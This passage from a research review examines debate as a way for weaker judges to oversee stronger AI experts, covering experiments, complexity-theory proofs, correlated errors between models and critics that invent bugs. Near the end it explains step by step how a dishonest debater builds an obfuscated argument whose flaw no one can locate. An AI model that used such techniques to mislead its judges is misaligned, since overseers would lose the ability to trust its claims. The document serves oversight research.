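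The gap separates the successful pairings from the failures, but it does not predict the size of the gain. Opus had the smallest gap of the three successful pairings and the largest gain. Elasky and colleagues present the gap explanation as a hypothesis that fits five pairings, and warn that they cannot cleanly separate the gap from broader differences in capability.

### Where the gain came from

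In the three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong answers in debate than in consultancy, a drop of 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers. They rejected about as many right answers in both. In the larger Qwen pairing, about 26 percent of the programs were wrong. The judge accepted roughly 61 percent of the wrong programs in consultancy and 33 percent in debate, and about 95 percent of the right programs in both. The proposer's gain from being right, k(p − q) in the earlier model, is the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong programs. It was about 0.34 in consultancy and 0.62 in debate.

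The Opus judge still accepted about 47 percent of wrong answers in debate. The critic helped this judge differently, mainly by vouching for right answers. When Opus 4.5 saw an answer alone, it rejected about a third of the right ones. Adding the critic's first statement raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.5 points. False positives fell compared with consultancy but rose slightly compared with showing the judge only the answer. A critic that earned 1 − *r* would have no reason to vouch for right answers.

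Part of the measured benefit of debate also came from a weak comparison condition, consultancy. The original prompt told judges to trace an example themselves, treat the proposer's defense as biased, and demand a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions in the larger Qwen pairing, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while the debate score rose only from 0.833 to 0.847. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, which they consider the more robust figure. They did not rerun the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the gains for Gemini and Opus could be inflated too.

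The best test of the critic-judge gap changed only the judge. It is stronger evidence than the comparison between pairings because the problems, answers and objections stayed the same. Elasky and colleagues gave the same Qwen transcripts, with the original prompt, to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the experts. Shown only the answers, it scored 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the smaller judge, so the critic's advantage fell from 19 points to 5 or 6. The gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. When the larger judge was used with the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

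Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict on 94 to 99 percent of questions whether the debate continued into rebuttals or stopped after that message. Stopping there cut the cost of the larger Qwen pairing from about 6 cents to 2 cents per problem. More text from the proposer's side did not provide the same benefit. A second consultant, defending an answer of its own, made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points. Elasky and colleagues limit the finding about rebuttals to experts that have not been trained on the verdicts.

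In the successful pairings, the judge's final macro-F1 was within about three points of the critic's. A researcher could therefore have used the critic's opinion as the reward, without a judge, and done about as well. A judge becomes necessary when the critic has an incentive to mislead, but these critics had not been trained to win. The experiment shows that a weaker judge can use most of an honest critic's knowledge, but it gives little evidence about whether the judge could resist a dishonest one.

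### Checking an objection or summarizing it

Elasky and colleagues' second condition is that the judge verifies objections instead of summarizing them. To measure this, they had Claude Opus review transcripts and answer questions about them, including whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the three successful pairings, judges had done so in 78 to 100 percent of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic.

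The other two judges checked less once a critic had spoken. gpt-oss-20B checked 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic and 16 to 31 percent with one. Qwen3-4B checked 61 to 67 percent of the time without a critic and 25 to 53 percent with one. The exact percentages are uncertain because nobody has compared the reviewer's labels with a human's, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B would still appear if the reviewer was equally strict or lenient throughout.

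One puzzle shows what checking adds. The proposer claimed that the output grid had four quadrants, with copies of the input in the top left and bottom right and flipped versions in the other two. In consultancy, the judge confirmed cells that the proposer had already pointed out, then accepted the answer. In debate, the critic objected to the second copy but later dropped the point. The judge checked it anyway, found that the input appeared only once in each of the five training outputs, and rejected the answer.

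In the earlier example, gpt-oss-20B was the judge that dismissed the correct objection about n = 0. The critic had named the right input but the wrong output, 0 instead of 4. Tracing the code would have revealed both the critic's mistake and the program's bug, but the judge argued against a different formula from earlier in the exchange.

Checking can also lead a judge to reject a correct answer. In the larger Qwen pairing, both experts endorsed a correct program, but the judge rejected it because of a bug it had made up. It claimed that the code would use the index −1 and overwrite the last item of a list, although the line above prevented that. The original prompt's instruction to verify independently may have encouraged such inventions. Critics also objected to sound answers more often for code (3 to 11 percent of all cases) than for puzzles (less than 2 percent). Elasky and colleagues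 suggest that a fabricated trace through a program looks plausible to a judge who isn't running it, while the examples in a puzzle quickly expose a fabricated rule.

The five pairings cannot show which condition matters more, because both held in three of them and both failed in two. Summarizing may not have hurt gpt-oss-20B, which scored 0.79 with or without a critic and would have dropped to about 0.73 if it had followed the critic every time.

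However, a judge that checks the critic's objections could do better than either party alone. Suppose there are 100 wrong programs. The judge catches 60 of them alone, and the critic catches 47, including 20 that the judge misses. If the judge can verify every true objection, it will catch 80. So a critic that is worse than the judge overall can still help if it finds flaws the judge misses.

### Flaws that both copies miss

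In all five pairings the critic was a copy of the proposer. The Gemini critic objected to about 78 percent of wrong answers, the two Qwen critics to 73 and 63 percent, Opus to 49 percent and gpt-oss to 47 percent. These figures are upper limits on the find rate k, because a critic may object to a wrong answer for a bad reason. They include the effect of any blind spots the critic shares with the proposer, but they don't measure how many more flaws a different model would have found.

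In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check their own answers, answers from their own family, and answers from other families on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often an answer is right if the checker has accepted it than if nobody has checked. Self-checking brought the smallest improvement and checking across families the largest. Among the models trained to follow instructions, stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

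Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check adds little. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of outputs from Qwen3 models but in only 1 to 2 percent of outputs from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the errors that reach a copy of the proposer have already survived one check by the same model.

A model may also favor its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Adjusted for each model's general leniency, the odds that it accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because 79 percent of the time it repeated the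 original error or came close to it.

Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower test. They identified the smallest visible difference between the proposed answer and a rival one, asked a fresh copy of the model to look for it without seeing either answer, and used what the copy observed to decide between them. This reversed 24 percent of the wrong acceptances and 12 percent of the right ones. So a copy can catch some of the model's errors when it has something specific to look for, though it missed most of them.

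*VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a copy can still help check long tasks. It can focus on one claim, look up a source or repeat a calculation, and compare several attempts and look where they disagree. These all change what the critic examines without changing the model. A critic that only rereads the answer has none of these advantages.

### How different are different models?

Choosing an opponent from another developer only partly avoids shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they differed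 in company and architecture.

Some overlap in answers is unavoidable, because good models often agree by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If each is right 90 percent of the time, they would agree on at least 81 percent of questions by chance. Observed agreement of 90 percent would then give a κ of roughly 0.09/0.19, or 0.47. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance. CAPA also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

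Goel and colleagues found that κ rose with capability across 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. They also found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after controlling for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent. The judges had no critic, and Goel and colleagues leave debate to future work, but the results suggest that an error shared by all three roles may pass without objection.

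Two studies from 2026 express the overlap in judges' errors as a number of independent votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a figure of about 3.5 for ten judges, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

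An opponent needs only one good objection, not a majority, so the number of effective votes overstates the problem for debate. A more relevant figure is how often every available model is wrong at once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that every model on its panel was wrong on the same 51 items, about 5 percent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. No opponent from that panel would have exposed those errors.

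The overlap in errors varies widely between pairs of models, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how much two models fail together with the same wrong answer. Across four pairs answering difficult science questions, this measure ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. Testing candidate opponents on the proposer's known errors is therefore a better way to choose one than relying on a difference in developer.

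### When the experts pull further ahead

A more capable opponent may know about more flaws, but if the proposer improves as well, the judge has to follow a dispute between two experts who are both further beyond it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes with this distance. They used Elo ratings, the system known from chess, in which a player rated *a* beats one rated *b* with probability

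1 / (1 + 10<sup>(b − a)/400</sup>)

A 400-point rating lead corresponds to 10 to 1 odds of winning. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. They then gave each model separate ratings for judging debates and for debating, and fitted curves relating these skills to general ability.

At a gap of 400 points, the curves imply that debate succeeds 51.7 percent of the time. Three other oversight games, including one in which a model looks for a backdoor hidden in a program, had success rates between 9.4 and 13.5 percent. But a judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. Debate at this gap was therefore less than two percentage points better than guessing, and its success rate approaches 50 percent as the gap widens.

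On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, more capable models were better judges, but debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected the flat ratings because the debaters argue against each other. They found this promising because it suggests that a capable judge might hold up against very persuasive experts. However, the 51.7 percent is an estimate from fitted curves. Their debaters also had to defend assigned sides and could not agree with each other as Elasky and colleagues' critics could.

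A larger gap between opponent and judge increased the gain from debate in one experiment and reduced success in the other. In the first, Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic improves on what the judge can do alone, and a weaker judge has more room to improve. Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.833 in debate and Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.837 on the same transcripts, although the smaller model was far worse without a critic. Debate only helps if the judge can check the critic's objections, and a judge's ability to solve the problems itself is a poor guide to whether it can. Gemini 3 Flash could solve 13 percent of its puzzles and gained 14 points from debate, while Qwen3-4B could solve 52 percent of its programming problems and gained nothing.

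## Narrowing a dispute to a step the judge can check

The critic in "Construct a tree" could refute a program with a single input. A wrong total for a long list of numbers can't be refuted as quickly, because the opponent's own total is only a rival claim. The experts can still settle the dispute by narrowing it, round by round, to one number that the judge can look up.

### A false total has a false half

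Suppose an expert claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,100, when the true total is 50,000. The judge has no time to add a thousand numbers. The opponent disputes the total, so the expert has to state the totals of the first 512 numbers and the last 512. The expert says 24,800 and 25,300, and the judge checks that these add up to 50,100. The second half actually totals 25,200, so the opponent disputes that half. The expert then splits those 512 numbers into two groups of 256, and so on. After ten rounds one number is left, and the expert has had to claim that it is 147. The judge looks it up, finds 47, and rejects the original total.

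Choosing the subtotals cleverly doesn't help the expert. The two subtotals must add up to the claimed total, so their errors must add up to its error of 100. The expert may put the whole error in one half, or claim 300 too much in one and 200 too little in the other, but at least one half is always false. An expert whose total is right can state true subtotals every time, and the last number will then be right whichever halves the opponent disputes.

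The opponent has to know which half's subtotal is false. It can find out by adding up one half, because if that subtotal is right, the other must be wrong. Over ten rounds the opponent reads 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 numbers, which is about as much work as adding up the whole list, while the judge does ten additions and looks up one number. The method therefore moves nearly all of the checking to the opponent without reducing the total amount of work.

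If the first expert always keeps the error in one half, an opponent who guesses in all ten rounds reaches the false number once in 1,024 attempts, no better than looking up a number at random. An opponent who picks the false half 95 percent of the time in each round still gets all ten right only about 60 percent of the time. A judge who adds and looks up numbers correctly accepts every true objection and no false ones (p = 1 and q = 0 in the earlier model), so the first expert's gain from being right equals the find rate k, which is 0.6 here.

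### From sums to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count primes. The experts need 100 rounds to settle how many primes there are below 2<sup>100</sup>, and the judge then checks whether one number is prime. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers in that range, and the best known algorithm would still take something like 10<sup>15</sup> steps to count the primes among them. Over 100 rounds, an opponent who is right 95 percent of the time in each round would reach the error in fewer than 1 percent of debates.

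Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to work out how hard a question a debate could settle if nobody made mistakes. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems that such a procedure can solve, and represents what the judge can do alone. NP contains the problems whose solutions such a procedure can check, like a completed Sudoku, and represents a judge with one expert who proposes a solution. If an opponent may reply, the first expert needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another requirement of this kind.

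PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in debate gives the right answer, if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

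The proof relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a game of alternating moves. The idea is again to halve the computation repeatedly. A computer with S bits of memory has roughly 2<sup>S</sup> possible states, and if it returns to one it is stuck in a loop, so a computation that finishes takes at most about 2<sup>S</sup> steps. The first expert claims that the computation ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains halfway through. If the claimed ending is false, either the halfway state is false or the ending doesn't follow from it. The opponent names the faulty half, and the experts repeat the process on that half. After about S rounds, or 30 for a computation of a billion steps, they disagree about a single step.

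In this theorem, both experts have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge is an algorithm that never misapplies its rule. Irving and colleagues call such results "analogies only" and do not expect trainable models to solve all of PSPACE. Still, the theorem shows that a judge's weakness need not by itself limit what debate can settle.

A human judge may still fall short of the algorithm. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. Because she called it the first mistake, she can't then reject the earlier results that the lemma uses. The dispute narrows to one inference, and the judge checks its logic without knowing what half the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, and ask whether an expert could include a statement that looks logical but hides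 a flaw.

The halving also fails for computations that involve chance. In a simulation with random steps, a dishonest expert can choose the outcomes so that each step is plausible but the result is absurd. If the expert reports a hundred coin tosses that all came up heads, no single toss is suspicious, and the opponent cannot point to either half as false.

### Two servers, one of them honest

Cryptographers have used competing experts to check work done on someone else's computers. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues trace this use to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client gives the same program to two servers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, the client uses binary search to find the first step where their computations differ, then runs that step itself. The client gets the right result as long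 as at least one server is honest, even if it doesn't know which.

Debate uses a reward meant to produce an honest expert, instead of assuming that one server is honest. That helps when nobody can vouch for either expert. But if two copies of a model make the same mistake, they are like two faulty servers, and their agreement is no evidence that the result is right. An honest server also has an easier job than an honest debater, because it only has to run a program someone else wrote, while an expert who recommends a research plan usually has no such program to run.

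### What honesty costs the expert

In the PSPACE protocol, an honest expert may need exponentially many steps to work out a halfway state. A liar can make one up with no effort, and the opponent would need longer than anyone has to find the false half. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that avoid this problem. If a task takes T steps, the honest expert needs only about T log T, and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The protocols are "doubly efficient" because the honest expert's work stays close to what the task itself requires and the judge's work is far smaller still. In exchange, they cover fewer problems than PSPACE, only those where an honest expert can carry out the task, or verify a proposed solution, in polynomial time.

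Another protocol avoids the rounds of halving by having the first expert write out every step at once. For the 1,024 numbers, the expert would write the running total after each number. If the final total is wrong, some line doesn't follow from the one before it, and the opponent gives that line's position. The judge reads that line, the previous one and a single number from the list.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this setting *cross-examination*. The judge can read selected parts of what the experts wrote, and either side can question a separate copy of the other expert that has not seen the rest of the debate. A dishonest expert then has to give consistent answers across copies that can't communicate.

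Many tasks include steps that require human judgment. In a long contract, for instance, a person has to decide whether each passage means what it should. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as a *black box* that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The experts predict what a person would answer, and the judge asks an actual person only about the disputed step. The number of passages a person has to read therefore doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

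The black box is also the theoretical reason for having a second expert. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that a single expert can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, if the problem is given in exact mathematical form. The proof fails when the computation queries a black box. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 500 of its clauses are sound. A single expert can vouch for all 500, but the judge has to read every one to check, because a bad clause could be anywhere. If an opposing expert identifies a bad clause, the judge only has to read that one.

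Chen and colleagues show that one expert is enough when the result is robust, meaning that a small fraction of wrong answers can't change it, because the judge can then check answers at random. If at least 10 percent of the answers must be wrong before the result changes, 30 random checks will find a wrong one about 96 percent of the time. An opposing expert matters most when a few wrong answers can change the result.

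People also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues added a protocol that treats human answers as random. At each step, the first expert states the probability that a person would say yes. Both experts then pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and record a yes if the result is no larger than the stated probability. The result is random as long as one expert picks at random, so a liar can no longer report a hundred heads in a row. The opponent may stop at any step and dispute the stated probability.

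In one example, the first expert reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The expert leaves out one study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks human raters about the study, and the first expert wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it can be very large. It depends on K, which measures how fragile the result is. If every probability shifts by at most some small amount, the chance of a final yes shifts by at most K times that amount. For K = 1, as in a task with one judgment, the judge in the published protocol collects 192 × 150² × ln 100 ratings, or about 20 million, to settle a dispute. These constants make the proof work, and a practical version could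 presumably use a looser test with far fewer ratings.

The number also grows with the square of K, and K can be large. Take a checklist of 1,000 items that passes only if every answer is yes. Lowering the probability of each yes from 1 to 0.999 reduces the chance of passing from 1 to 0.37, so K is at least 630.

The protocols also require that the experts can predict human answers accurately and that those answers are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions. An expert who knew of such a question could build an argument around it, and no opponent could win by pointing to it, because the raters would side with the first expert. The protocols also require a written argument that a patient enough person could check from beginning to end. Where no such argument exists, an expert may offer an obfuscated argument, in which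 nobody can find the faulty step.

### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how few bits the judge can read, counting both the input and the experts' statements, and still always reach the right verdict. They call this number the *debate query complexity*.

They derive an upper limit by cross-examination. Any yes-or-no computation on inputs of a fixed length can be laid out as a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. In a circuit with s gates, reading Bob's number takes log₂ s bits. The judge then reads the output of that gate and its two inputs, for a total of

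log₂ s + 3

For a million gates this is about 23 bits, and 20 of them only tell the judge where to look.

The judge's procedure is a computation too, so the experts can debate it in the same way. Alice writes out what the judge would compute from the whole debate, and Bob points to an error in her account. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method to show that a debate can settle any PSPACE problem with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. They also proved that the problems debates can settle with so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class in which the computer also receives a fixed hint for each input length.

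A judge can't read many fewer bits than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits one at a time, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> different positions across all possible runs. So if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, ℓ must be at least log₂ n. This limit drops by only three bits if the judge may choose positions at random and be wrong up to a third of the time.

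Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is somewhat optimistic, because 20, which is log₂ of a million, is the lower limit. If the judge's procedure took a trillion gates, their upper limit would be 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

The measure counts the places where the judge looks, but not how long it takes to understand each one. In the caffeine example, one place could be an entire study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume experts with unlimited computing power, so although the judge reads less, their result lacks the 2023 protocols' guarantee that an honest expert can make its case with a feasible amount of computation. They list as open questions whether the logarithmic figure holds for experts with limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models come close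 to it.

### When the parts do not settle the whole

Halving works for a total because if both halves are correct, so is their sum. Not all evidence combines this way. Suppose the question is whether the same person wrote two anonymous letters. The letters share ten features, such as odd spellings and a kind of paper, and each feature is three times as likely if the author is the same. If the features are independent, together they multiply the odds of a single author by 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000. If they all appear because both writers went to the same school, together they multiply the odds by only about 3, little more than one feature would alone. The ten claims are true in both cases, so if the expert wrongly treats the features as independent, the opponent won't find the mistake in either half of the list.

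The opponent can object that the features aren't independent. The judge then has to decide how much to reduce the 59,000. The experts could split up this question too, by asking how much each feature adds given the ones before it. The answers would then multiply correctly, but the judge couldn't check them separately, because judging the tenth feature would require keeping the other nine in mind.

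Irving and colleagues recognized this difficulty and thought an expert could summarize several lines of evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They wrote that this works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the evidence, but they were not sure it works in general. They also suggested that experts state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the expert had overstated it. This protects honest arguments that include weak evidence, but it doesn't help in the example of the letters, because nobody there has overstated any single point.

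Even when everyone accepts a simple rule for combining the parts, the opponent has a harder time finding an error when the result is close. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim counts as true if most published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Her opponent, Bob, has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking from the 66 at random. But if Alice says that 50 papers do, she may be wrong about only one, which a random pick would find just 2 percent of the time.

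Li and colleagues turned this into a protocol. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob wins immediately if he shows that small errors in her answers would too easily reverse the result. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the rule for combining them, and Alice has to divide that claim in turn. They repeat this until a person judges the last claim. Unlike the PSPACE protocol, this one never requires Bob to know which claim is false, which a real opponent may be unable to work out.

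*Fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, measures how fragile each division is. If a claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of being led to a false part, so after d divisions he has at least a 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> chance of reaching a false claim that a person can judge. For the 66 papers ρ is about 4, and for the 50 papers it is 50. With three levels of division, the chance of catching Alice is at least 1 in 64 for the 66 papers, and 200 repetitions would catch her about 96 percent of the time. For the 50 papers, the guaranteed chance in a single run is only 1 in 125,000.

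No protocol can do much better if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking one question at a time. Li and colleagues proved that the two then need on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> answers between them. This is consistent with the results on doubly-efficient debate, because there the judge asks about a single step but the opponent has already worked out what people would say about all the other steps.

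The protocol also excludes some true answers. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are sound, an honest Alice loses unless she can find a less fragile argument. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people should distrust a conclusion that requires many uncertain judgments to all be right. Their argument is persuasive for a survey of research, but less so for a contract or a mathematical proof, where every part has to hold. A contract with 500 clauses has a ρ of 500, and in work of this kind somebody still has to know which part is bad.

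In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski questions whether debate should rest on breaking problems up at all. *Factored cognition* is the idea that people can split sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ideally, a person could put questions to copies of themselves, who could consult further copies, and so on. Demski is unsure whether such a hierarchy would give the best answers or whether debate approximates it. He offers a separate argument for debate, which leads him to propose different payoffs.

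Debate can work without a complete breakdown of the question. Confirming a right answer by breaking it up requires a tree of subquestions whose lowest answers a person can verify, but the judge can reject a wrong answer with just one objection that a person can verify, as in "Construct a tree". A right answer then wins only because the opponent has not refuted it, which is weak evidence that it is right if the find rate is low.

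One objection can also be enough when the judge has to weigh the evidence as a whole. If the opponent could produce a third letter with nine of the ten features, written by someone else from the same school, the judge would see at once that the features are weak evidence of who the author was. Without such a letter, the judge still has to decide how much the ten features depend on one another.

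## When the opponent cannot show where the flaw is

An opponent with a third letter from the same school can show it to the judge, but an opponent who has read thousands of letters and is simply sure that two people wrote these has nothing to show. The find rate k in the earlier model counts only flaws that the opponent can point to, so it can be close to zero even for an opponent who recognizes almost every wrong answer.

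### Recognizing a bad answer without explaining it

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) compares a model's skill at telling whether an answer has a flaw (discrimination) with its skill at naming the flaw in a way that a person accepts (critique). The *discrimination-critique gap* is how much better the model is at discrimination than at critique. Unlike the critic-judge gap, it compares two skills of the same model.

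Researchers trained GPT-3-style models to summarize some aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, although the story ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". A useful critique would be that the story is set in a video game. A single model learned all the tasks together, so any information it has about a mistake when writing a summary should also be available when it criticizes that summary.

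To measure both skills on one scale, Saunders and colleagues used each to choose between two of the model's answers to the same question. For discrimination, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and they kept the one with the lower estimate. For critique, the model criticized both answers, a person rated how serious each criticism was, and they kept the answer with the milder one. Unhelpful criticisms counted as the mildest. They then checked how often the chosen answer beat the first answer, counting a tie as half a win. Choosing at random scores 50 percent, and always choosing the better answer scores 75 percent, because half the time the first answer is already the better one and choosing it counts as a tie.

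Discrimination did better than critique on summaries and on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to letters so that every clause in a list holds. A critic of a 3-SAT answer only has to name one clause that fails, yet the models were better at detecting that an answer was wrong than at naming the clause. Critique did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. The test favors critique because a critic can raise an objection it is unsure of and rely on the person to reject it if it is bad.

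On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. It may have shrunk on most of the puzzles, but it grew on reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may know about problems they don't put into words. Another possible explanation is that a discriminator recognizes a style that often comes with flaws, without identifying any flaw in the particular summary. Getting better at describing flaws can't close any part of the gap that arises this way, because the discriminator hasn't found a specific flaw to describe.

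The critiques still helped people find flaws, though people missed more than half of them even with that help. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and asked other people to criticize them. The critics found the flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with eight model-written critiques. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed, at 73 percent without help and 71 percent with it.

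These results describe models from 2022 that had learned only from examples. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models as critics of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, the critics' critiques were preferred to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", although most of that data was not code.

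However, the critics also invented bugs, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. We can't tell from these counts whether the discrimination-critique gap has narrowed, because they leave out bugs that a critic detects but can't describe. Training a critic to convince a judge could narrow the gap, but could also teach the critic to invent more convincing bugs.

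Experiments by Elasky and colleagues in 2026 measured this indirectly. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges did almost as well as the positions their critics had taken before writing any argument, so little of the critics' knowledge was lost before it reached the judges. But the judges could see which side the critic had taken, and may have learned from that as well as from the argument. Flaws are also easy for a critic to show in code and grid puzzles, because a wrong program fails on some input and a wrong rule conflicts with some example.

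### How to build an obfuscated argument

A dishonest expert can deliberately make an argument that the opponent knows is wrong but cannot show to be wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, had people debate physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or exploiting ambiguity. Even so, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong.

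Suppose Dana, a dishonest debater, has to defend a false claim F. She picks a related claim A that she thinks is 50 percent likely to be true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two statements is false. If A is true, the implication is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the implication holds, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. Neither Dana nor her opponent knows which statement is false.

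She can then repeat the trick. To defend A, she picks another uncertain claim B, and argues both that B implies A and that this implication itself implies A. If A is true, both new statements are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on B. She splits the other statement in the same way, using a claim C. That leaves four statements, each equally likely to be the single false one. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 statements.

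Dana looks for subclaims that are probably true if her answer is right but have only an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Each should support her answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After making many such subclaims, either she is defending something true or she has accumulated enough false assumptions to make her answer easy to defend.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them. A liar claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but can't reliably tell which without the ability to factor RSA-2048. If the liar keeps dividing the range, the opponent has the same problem at every step.

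They don't think this particular argument would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics arguments had no such obvious sign of a flaw. Barnes and Christiano built obfuscated arguments about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and as far as they could tell, they could do the same for every physics question they were studying. But according to the discussion under their post, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

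### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to be true, but exactly one is false. The honest opponent can say only that each step has a 0.1 percent chance of being the false one. If the opponent picks a step at random and the judge checks it perfectly, the liar wins 999 debates out of 1,000. In the earlier model, k = 0.001, p = 1 and q = 0, so the first expert gains only 0.001 by being right.

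A judge who checks 20 steps finds the error 2 percent of the time, and would have to check 900 to find it 90 percent of the time. If the judge initially thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as to contain one false step, finding no error in 20 steps should raise their confidence that it is sound only from 50 to 50.5 percent.

Random checks work much better when an argument fails only if many steps are false, as in Chen and colleagues' result. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to check, or if it would still be correct with a few errors.

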